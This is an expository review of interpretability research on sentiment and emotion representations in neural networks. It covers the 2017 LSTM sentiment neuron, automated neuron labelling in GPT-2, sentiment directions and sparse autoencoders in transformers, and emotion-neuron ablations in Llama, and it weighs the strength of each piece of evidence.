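Both datasets are split almost evenly between positive and negative, so a classifier that called everything positive would score about 50%. One word was enough to lower accuracy to about that level on the short Stanford sentences. IMDB reviews are roughly ten times as long, and accuracy on them barely changed with one word but fell to about 50% with ten.

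These results are for the full vector of 4,096 units. Donnelly and Roegiest didn't test the sentiment neuron separately. It would very likely respond in a similar way, since OpenAI had already found that single strong words shift it sharply, but these results don't measure how large its response would be.

Averaging removes most of the weakness because it limits how much an added word can count. "Wonderful" and the space before it take up ten bytes, so when added to a 100-byte sentence they make up about 9% of the average. The final state has no such limit, because the forget gates can discard most of what a cell held before the last word. On unaltered Stanford sentences, however, averaging scores 3.7 points lower than the final state. Using both together gave the best score on unaltered IMDB reviews, 93.86%, but left the classifier nearly as easy to fool on the Stanford set as the final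 state alone.

The test is also somewhat harsh, because Donnelly and Roegiest count any change of answer as an error. A complaint followed by "Wonderful" is no longer quite the same text, and a human reader might take it as mixed or sarcastic. Tracking the latest change in tone helps a model predict the next few bytes, and Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as an estimate of *local* sentiment. The problem is treating that estimate as a measure of the whole review's sentiment.

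### Selective units in image classifiers

Donnelly and Roegiest present their results as agreeing with a broader finding about neural networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind studied image classifiers to learn whether good networks depend on individual units, and whether the most selective units are the most important.

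To answer the question about dependence, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with some of the labels shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. When the researchers set more and more units to zero, in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. They reason that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something the network uses. They also trained 200 networks on true labels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

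To measure selectivity, they computed each unit's average activation for every class and compared the highest average, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and checked whether removing the selective ones did more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

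This is good evidence that a unit can be highly selective without being important, but it is much weaker evidence about the sentiment neuron in particular. Even if the correlation is near zero over thousands of units, one of them could still matter a great deal. The selectivity index also assumes that activations are never negative, but the sentiment neuron's can be negative or positive. If it averaged 0.5 on positive reviews and −0.5 on negative ones, the formula would divide by zero. Morcos and colleagues also caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general, and that their results may not carry over.

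Donnelly and Roegiest also cite this work for the idea that reliance on interpretable neurons may be a sign of overfitting. That idea doesn't seem to apply well to OpenAI's model, which was trained on 82 million reviews in a single pass and so had little opportunity to memorise them. Also, a classifier's reliance on one unit doesn't show that the language model relies on it.

Researchers have also disputed how to interpret such ablations in image networks. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit hardly affected overall accuracy but clearly reduced accuracy on particular classes. Similarly, a sentiment classifier without the sentiment neuron might do almost as well on average but noticeably worse on some kinds of text, such as long reviews with a mixed verdict. Donnelly and Roegiest's overall scores would not show that drop.

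*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes some of the conflicting results to redundancy, since other units can compensate for a missing one. It also points out that removing a unit from a finished network can't show whether the network needed to learn that unit. Testing this for sentiment would require training a language model with a penalty for concentrating sentiment in one unit, then checking whether it predicted reviews less accurately.

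### Which of the 2017 claims survive

OpenAI, NVIDIA, Donnelly and Roegiest, and Denk all found a strong sentiment unit in LSTMs trained on enough Amazon reviews. The finding has held up well for this kind of network and text, but these results are little evidence of whether other models have such a unit.

The claim that one number is enough to classify sentiment is true for long, strongly worded film reviews, but less so for single sentences, where the full set of units does 3 to 5 points better. The claim that the neuron holds almost all of the model's sentiment information is true only in the sense that the other units add little to what the neuron provides, and even that is truer on IMDB than elsewhere. Steering probably works to some extent, but less reliably than the published samples imply.

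The 2017 model is more accurately described as spreading information about sentiment across many units, one of which tracks it unusually clearly.

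## Negative-sentiment neurons in GPT-2, labelled by another language model

Researchers found the sentiment neuron by starting with a concept and looking for a unit that matched it. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that starts with the neurons instead. GPT-4 described what each feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, seemed to respond to. Others have since applied the method to GPT-2 small and to newer models. Anyone can now search the labels for words like "disappointment" and find candidate sentiment neurons within minutes, but checking whether the labels are right takes much more work.

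### Writing a label and scoring it

The method starts by running a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data and picked the five that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received those five as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, along with a few worked examples, and wrote a short description. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the figures as 50,000 texts and the top 20. On either account, each label is based on fewer than one in 2,000 of the texts.

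In a second pass, GPT-4 gets the label and some new excerpts, but not the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the actual ones $a_t$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words "The deal was a bitter disappointment" are 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 and 9, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 2, 0, 0, 6 and 8 from the label. The correlation is about 0.91. Doubling all the predictions would leave it unchanged, so the score depends on how well the predictions match the pattern of the activations, not their absolute size.

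Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no firing. OpenAI therefore scored each label on a mixture of excerpts, which Huang and colleagues describe as five containing top activations and five chosen at random.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which they call ablation scoring. They replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measure how far its output probabilities move from normal. They compare this with the shift $D_{\text{mean}}$ that results from fixing the neuron at its average:

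$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the predicted activations shift the output by 0.002 and the average activation shifts it by 0.010, the label scores 0.8. Because the score depends on the ratio of the two shifts, a neuron with almost no influence on the output can still get a high score. The test also took a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

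### Few labels scored well

GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper *language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that "over 1,000" labels scored at least 0.8. That is about 0.33% of the total, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the same share. Huang and colleagues count 1,700, or about 0.55%. OpenAI adds that most of these well-explained neurons "are not very interesting".

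A typical label scores far lower. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, so the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in activation. Lee and colleagues got an average of about 0.12 using GPT-4 to label randomly chosen neurons, although they had to use a weaker model, GPT-3.5, for the predictions. Scores also fall in later layers and in larger models.

A neuron with a low score may still be meaningful. It may respond to several unrelated things, so that no short label fits, or GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern or misapplied a good label in the second pass. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, so GPT-4's labelling must account for some of the low scores.

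People can also find a label convincing when it predicts little. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team looked at the recorded activations of neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35 and rated GPT-4's labels for them about 4.4 out of 5 on average. In the team's own simulations, labels for neurons of this kind scored only about 0.23 on average.

Bills and colleagues also tried to get better scores by explaining directions instead of single neurons. They started with random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted each one to bring its activations closer to GPT-4's predictions. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions, because the researchers tuned them to raise this score and didn't tune the neurons. But it still suggests that concepts that fit in a short phrase are hard to find in single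 neurons.

### Two labels for one neuron

Neuronpedia, a public website that collects labels and activations for many models, has a page for neuron 5 in layer 2 of GPT-2 small. (It numbers layers from 0, so this is the third of twelve.) The page gives two labels:

| Model that wrote it | Label |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | "words expressing disappointment and negative emotions" |
| GPT-5 | emotional reactions to political deals and policy decisions, "especially displeasure or surprise" |

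Both models followed the same method, which Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes as OpenAI's with modifications by Johnny Lin. In late 2025 neither label had a score, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-2 XL are little help in estimating one. OpenAI released its own labels for GPT-2 small in July 2023, and it warned in its notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that it had used a slightly different method and that the results aren't directly comparable.

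The page also showed no activating texts, only the notice "No Known Activations", so a visitor had no evidence for choosing between the two labels. The same notice appears on Neuronpedia's page for another unit with a negative-emotion label, even though that page lists the unit as active 0.028% of the time, so the neuron may still fire.

Both labels could come from the same excerpts. If the neuron's strongest activations fell on "disappointed" and "outraged" in news stories about trade agreements, one model might reasonably describe the words and the other the stories. The labels still imply different behaviour on other text, and one could test this with sentences that vary the emotion and the topic separately. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the neuron's activation on "disappointed" can't depend on anything that comes later. The topic therefore has to come first:

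| Test sentence | Negative-emotion label | Political-reaction label |
|---|---|---|
| After the vote on the trade deal, she was disappointed | fires | fires |
| After the first spoonful of soup, she was disappointed | fires | silent |
| After the vote on the trade deal, she was astonished | silent | fires |
| After the vote on the trade deal, she was asleep | silent | silent |

A real test would need many sentences of each kind and many emotion words. If the neuron fired on "disappointed" in both settings but never on "miserable" or "furious", it would be detecting a single word, and both labels would be too broad. If it fired just as strongly on the last sentence, it would probably be responding to something else, such as the deal itself. The test would also need to sample ordinary text at every level of activation to see what else activates the neuron.

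Running OpenAI's scoring procedure on both labels might not show which is correct. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automatic labelling, points out that a label can be too broad or too narrow, and that this kind of score is biased toward recall, which favours broad labels. Suppose the political label is correct. The five top excerpts would then all be political, and both labels would lead to much the same predictions on them. The broad label would lose points only if a random excerpt happened to contain disappointment about something else. If 1% of excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is about 5%, so the broad label would usually score about as well as the correct one.

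Neuronpedia's labels for other GPT-2 small neurons raise similar doubts. Users labelled neuron 2331 in layer 6 "unpleasant experiences, like making a mess", while GPT-4 Turbo labelled it "words indicating a degree of intensity or strength". Words like "awful" could fit both. The label for neuron 2771 in layer 0 is GPT-4 Turbo's remark that the neuron "appears to be non-responsive to the given examples". Neuronpedia can display a label that no one has checked, so its labels are a starting point for research.

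### One unit, a different concept on each dataset

The political part of the second label could also reflect the texts used rather than the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found several cases of this in BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit, they looked at the ten sentences from one source that activated it most.

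Unit 221 seemed to detect something different in each set of texts, and anyone who had seen its top sentences from only one set could have labelled it confidently. On Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

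To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top activations or a random draw. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 randomly chosen units (80%), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences (14%), so a unit's top sentences usually did have something in common. But the units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. Random directions, which mix all the units arbitrarily, also produced patterns about as often as single units did, in 27 of 33 cases (82%).

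BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic. Sentences from the four sources also occupy different regions, so each source supplies a different group of neighbours. The top sentences can therefore share a topic because they are close together, even if the unit doesn't track that topic anywhere else.

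Some units did carry information that held up across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by each unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of word–unit pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a trend in the same direction in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce across four sources.

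This study is weaker evidence about GPT-2's neurons than about BERT's units, because Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the 768 coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special role, so it isn't surprising that they were no more meaningful than random directions. Feed-forward neurons might be more meaningful. But labelling from one collection of texts is risky for both, and neuron 5 is a good example. If much of the text used to label it was political news, its top examples would be mostly political even if it fired on disappointment of every kind.

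### Checking whether labelled neurons fire

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's best labels on a random sample of 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

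The neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels, and only 50% of the sentences on which they fired fit the label. Huang and colleagues call these figures the label's precision and recall, respectively. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

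The two figures combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, of 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, the F1 score was 0.00, so the real labels clearly carry information. But OpenAI's own score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it didn't identify the most accurate labels in the sample. Every label in the sample had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure, so this result shows only that the measure can't rank the top labels. It might still separate good labels from bad ones over the whole range.

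Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong label could get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the error affects the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that happening is about 0.5%.

Their test may be too strict because it counts a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, while OpenAI's labels are meant to describe a neuron's strongest activations. A neuron that reaches 8 on days of the week and 0.1 on city names would fail on the city names, even though a reader might think the label fair. The 50% figure therefore probably understates how well the labels describe strong activations. The strict threshold does less to explain the 64% figure, because those neurons stayed at or below zero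 on words that their labels cover.

The researchers then tested whether groups of neurons with similar labels would do better. A linear probe trained on the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to a given label raised F1 to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. A classifier can extract a concept from neurons that nobody would label with it, as in OpenAI's 2017 model, where 100 random units could outperform the sentiment neuron.

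Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Similarly, GPT-5's label for neuron 5 covers emotional reactions, "especially displeasure or surprise", which could include or exclude delight at a trade deal.

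### Changing the labelled neurons

A neuron may fire on a concept without playing any role in how the model uses that concept. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between two runs. Given "The year after 2000 is", GPT-2 XL should answer 2001, and given "The year after 2023 is", it should answer 2024. They would run the second prompt but give the neuron its value from the first. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

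They applied this kind of swap to neurons labelled as responding to numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations, which together make up 27% of all the labels. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals. For each concept they selected a share of the neurons at random, by GPT-4's label and score, or by how closely a neuron's activations matched the concept on the test inputs.

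On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the right labels worked about as well as swapping random ones. Swapping number neurons worked better than swapping random ones, but far worse than swapping neurons selected by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. That 20% is more than a thousand neurons, and the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

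So the labels are a poor guide to which neurons to edit. This isn't quite a refutation, because OpenAI had said that its method describes when a neuron fires, not its later effects. The comparison also favored selecting neurons by activation, since that method used the test inputs themselves. None of the tasks involved sentiment. A negative-emotion neuron might slightly change the probabilities of hundreds of words without changing the top answer, and a test that counts only changed answers would miss this. Measuring the effect would require ablating or steering the neuron on emotional and neutral text and recording the shift in probabilities.

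### Labels since 2023

Labels have improved, but researchers have measured the gains on different models with different tests, so no single figure summarizes them. Lee and colleagues got an early gain by simplifying the prompt. They showed the labelling model plain text followed by a list of the words that strongly activated the neuron, instead of an activation beside every token. With GPT-3.5 as the labeller, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, and the prompts were less than half as long. With GPT-4, the scores hardly changed.

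In 2024 the research organisation Transluce labelled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by generating several candidate descriptions for each and scoring them with a simulator. In 2026 Avrahamy and colleagues used these labels as a baseline for their own method. They start from a neuron's weights and look for nearby vectors that strongly affect a small set of vocabulary tokens and hardly affect the rest. Each neuron has dozens of these vectors, which they call vocabulary channels. A language model describes each channel from its top tokens and some activating texts, then merges the descriptions into one label for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations.

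To compare the two sets of labels, they showed another model, Gemini 3 Flash, a text that activated a neuron and asked which label explained it better. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the labels, and counted it as a tie if the two answers differed. On 150 random neurons, the new labels won 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. On the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, the new labels only roughly tied with a simpler method that combines top excerpts with the neuron's top tokens. The new labels are therefore better mainly at describing moderate activations, which labels based on top excerpts tend to miss.

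A win rate shows which of two labels is better, but both could be poor. Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the labels of individual channels in a way closer to Huang and colleagues' first test. A language model wrote 40 texts that fit a label and 40 that didn't, and the label passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the first set. In two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% and 58% of labels passed, against 20% to 25% of random labels. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, 46% and 47% passed. This test is easier than Huang and colleagues' because a label can pass even if the neuron doesn't activate on many of the texts that fit it.

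In their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) list more studies that use OpenAI's simulation score than any other measure. They object that a high score might reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label, and they see a growing demand for causal tests. Much of the field has moved from labelling neurons to labelling sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network learns from a model's activations.

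For researchers who still study neurons, the most useful change may be to give each neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to group the texts that activate a neuron by meaning, label each group and revise each label according to how well it predicts the activations. This could give neuron 5 one label for disappointment in general and another for reactions to political deals, and both could be right.

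## Sentiment and emotion in later models: single neurons or directions

Automatic labels describe neurons one at a time, so they can miss a concept that a model stores in a combination of neurons. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched transformers for sentiment, which OpenAI had found in a single LSTM unit, but they considered any direction in the model's activations, not just a single neuron. They found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open models, and the 2024 version of their paper adds Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. Other researchers still report neurons that are selective for single emotions, though their evidence is weaker.

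### Finding a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" with an adjective and verb that were both positive or both negative. They recorded the residual-stream vector at the adjective, using only about 30 adjectives of each kind, and computed a sentiment direction in five ways. The simplest subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find the direction where swapping the activation's component between a positive and a negative prompt most changes the model's next word.

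In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions have cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means identical, and below 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy versions of one direction. In the 2024 results, however, the lowest similarity between two methods is 0.46 in Gemma 2B and 0.30 in StableLM 3B. These values are still far above chance but too low to call the directions the same.

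The direction also tracks sentiment in ordinary web text. The researchers asked GPT-4 to classify the sentiment of the tokens with the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. In GPT-2 small, GPT-4's labels matched the direction on 78% to 89% of these tokens, depending on the method. The value also changes with context. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" starts out negative and turns positive in later layers, once the model has processed "never". The sign flipped in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples.

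### Patching and ablating the direction

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran it on one prompt and replaced only the part of the residual stream that lies along the direction. If $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, $x$ the current vector and $x^*$ the vector from a prompt with the opposite sentiment, the patched vector is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d + (x^* \cdot d)\,d$$

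Everything at right angles to $d$ stays as it was. They did this at a single layer of Pythia 1.4B and counted how often the model's prediction switched between positive and negative. They used the toy reviews, with adjectives the direction hadn't been fitted on, and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

| Method for finding the direction | Toy reviews flipped | Treebank phrases flipped |
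|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The random directions are an important control because they rule out that any small disturbance would flip the answer. But on real text only the DAS direction has a large effect, and DAS is the one method that optimises for this kind of effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that it can overfit, or push activations into a range the model doesn't normally reach. The toy results also look less precise than their decimals suggest, since every percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/22.

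When DAS used two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of flips on the Treebank fell to 49.0% and 39.4%. This is decent evidence that the part of the representation that carries over from the toy prompts to real reviews is one-dimensional. That dimension may still be a mixture of more specific sentiment directions, as the researchers suspect.

Tigges and colleagues ran an ablation test in Pythia 2.8B by replacing the value along the DAS direction with its average, at every token and layer, while the model classified Treebank sentences. They used only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, losing 76% of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On 2,000 IMDB reviews that the model had also classified correctly, ablating the DAS direction reduced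 accuracy from 100% to 57%.

This is stronger evidence of necessity than anyone has produced for the 2017 neuron, which Donnelly and Roegiest removed only from a classifier's inputs. But a random direction is a weak control, because it usually captures very little of the variation between reviews. A stronger control would be the direction of another concept that varies just as much, such as the film's genre.

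Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full effect, although commas express no opinion. The model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it and read it from there later. The value of OpenAI's LSTM unit similarly moved again at the end of a sentence. In toy stories about people who love or hate parties, the full stops became more important as the researchers inserted more irrelevant text. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 tokens of it.

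### The neurons that write to it

Neurons still matter if sentiment is a direction, because a neuron whose output vector points along it changes the model's running estimate of sentiment. In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues compare the output vectors of GPT-2 small's neurons with the direction. Most are close to unrelated to it, but a few are strongly aligned. Numbering layers from 0, they describe four of these:

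| Neuron | What seems to activate it |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, neuron 1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| Layer 5, neuron 671 | negative words after "didn't", "doesn't" and the like |
| Layer 6, neuron 828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| Layer 6, neuron 1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

Each of these neurons seems to respond to one construction in which the obvious reading of a word would be wrong, and presumably corrects the estimate. None is a sentiment neuron like OpenAI's. The researchers traced neuron 1605 back a little further by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Much of the difference came from an attention head that attends from "hesitate" to "not", and from a few neurons in the layer below, one of which fires on words like "don't" and "no".

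Tigges and colleagues rightly call these examples anecdotal. They described each neuron from its top-activating texts, a method whose weaknesses Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, and they didn't ablate any of the four. The appendix also doesn't rule out a single neuron that classifies sentiment well. Testing for one would require comparing the best single neuron with the whole set, as OpenAI did on IMDB.

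However, GPT-2's structure gives reason to doubt that it has an exact counterpart. The LSTM unit's value could be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas an activation in GPT-2's feed-forward layers can fall only slightly below zero. One neuron could therefore signal praise or complaint, but could not easily signal both. The residual stream has no such restriction, and whether it represents sentiment with one two-ended direction or two separate directions is partly a matter of description. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction $v$ for emotionally loaded words, whether positive or negative. With $s$ as the sentiment direction, $v+s$ points toward positive words and $v-s$ toward negative ones, so both descriptions can fit the same plane.

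### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The sentiment directions put weight on many coordinates of the residual stream. This alone is weak evidence of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share coordinates. A model could also spread a concept over every coordinate when it has more than enough dimensions for all its concepts.

Suppose each concept $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_i$. The model's vector is then $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$, and reading off concept $j$ gives

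$$x \cdot d_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles, but GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 such directions. Random directions in that space are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.036. If 20 other concepts are present at strength 1, their interference partly cancels and typically comes to about 0.16, which is small next to a signal of 1. With 400 present, it comes to about 0.72, and the reading is nearly useless. Superposition therefore works when only a few concepts are present at a time, and it makes neurons polysemantic.

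Tigges and colleagues found that tokens with middling values along the sentiment direction are mostly neutral, not mildly positive or negative. One would expect this if unrelated concepts also shift the value.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a much larger collection. In the usual form,

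$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus an L1 penalty on $f$, which keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Nobody has to choose a concept beforehand, but someone then has to work out what each of perhaps tens of thousands of features means.

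*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) reports that such features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons. If models store concepts this way, a search for a single sentiment neuron is likely to fail except in special cases.

Arora and colleagues argue for using neurons and list several problems that sparse autoencoders also have. The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. One concept can split into several narrower features. A broad feature can also fail to fire where a narrower one fires instead. Neurons are part of the original model, so using them requires no second network.

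### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is the small part of a model that does a particular task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) builds circuits from autoencoder features on the grounds that neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons make worse building blocks. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do".

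They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. They then measured $m$, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m(\text{nothing})$ is the score when every neuron is replaced by its average value. If the whole model scores 4.0, the circuit scores 3.8 and $m(\text{nothing})$ is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. A score near 0 in that test shows that the circuit is necessary. The two tests check causally whether a group of neurons is sufficient and whether it is necessary.

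About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both, and circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features. Two changes produced this result. Earlier work had measured the feed-forward layer's output, which sums the neurons' contributions, and using that output requires circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's value before that sum. They also used a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, which closed the remaining gap.

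This result weakens the claim that neurons are useless units of analysis, but it doesn't show that single neurons represent single concepts. A polysemantic neuron can belong to a small circuit for one task and to other circuits for quite different tasks. The result also covers only short template sentences, with 40 held-out pairs for each of four templates. Grammatical number is simpler than sentiment, yet handling it still took around 200 neurons.

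Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2026) describes models whose weights are mostly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but the models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. In a post of the same title, the team calls them "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and doubts that anyone will build frontier models this way. These models show that transformers can have concept neurons, but they provide little evidence of how common such neurons are in ordinary transformers.

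### Neurons selected for single emotions

The most direct successor to the 2017 finding at the level of neurons concerns six emotions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, had another model write about 300,000 short dialogues, each meant to express only anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They ran 95% of these through Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, and recorded the share $P_{u,e}$ of tokens in dialogues of emotion $e$ on which neuron $u$ fires. They turned the six shares into proportions that add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

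$$\hat{P}_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{u,e'}}, \qquad H_u = -\sum_e \hat{P}_{u,e} \log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

A neuron that fires equally often for all six emotions has the maximum entropy, about 1.79. One that fires on 2% of tokens in disgust dialogues and 0.1% of tokens in dialogues for each of the other five emotions has an entropy of about 0.82. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as emotion neurons.

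A rule that selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy will always find "emotion neurons", so the counts are not evidence that such neurons exist. In the 8B model, the counts range from 1,070 for surprise to 1,882 for anger and add up to 9,069. Since 1% of the model's feed-forward neurons is only about 4,590, the average selected neuron seems to be counted for two emotions. Anger and disgust share 48% of their neurons. The formula also favours neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fired on three tokens in the whole dataset, all in disgust dialogues, would get a perfect score.

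The better evidence comes from ablation. When Lee and colleagues switched off the disgust neurons in the 8B model, accuracy on disgust dialogues in the held-out 5% fell from 96.11% to 37.22%. Switching off the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and switching off the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, switching off the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, but switching off the disgust neurons had almost no effect, despite the large drop in the 8B model.

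Lee and colleagues explain the ablations that did not lower accuracy by suggesting that other neurons took over from the missing ones, and they warn against concluding that those emotions have no neurons. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a drop in accuracy is taken as confirmation and the lack of one can be attributed to backup neurons. Ablating larger groups could help distinguish between emotions that have backup neurons and emotions that have no neurons of their own. For disgust in the 70B model, they increased the share of neurons ablated from 1% to 5%, and accuracy still changed only mildly.

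The ablation may have lowered accuracy on disgust by making the model favour a similar label, without removing much of what it knew about disgust. Most of the misclassified disgust dialogues were labelled "anger". Accuracy on disgust dialogues alone can't show whether the model lost knowledge of disgust or only shifted towards the other label. Lee and colleagues ran a useful control by ablating the neurons of the other emotions, but they report no test with random neurons. Ideally, the comparison set would have the same number of neurons, from the same layers and with similar firing rates.

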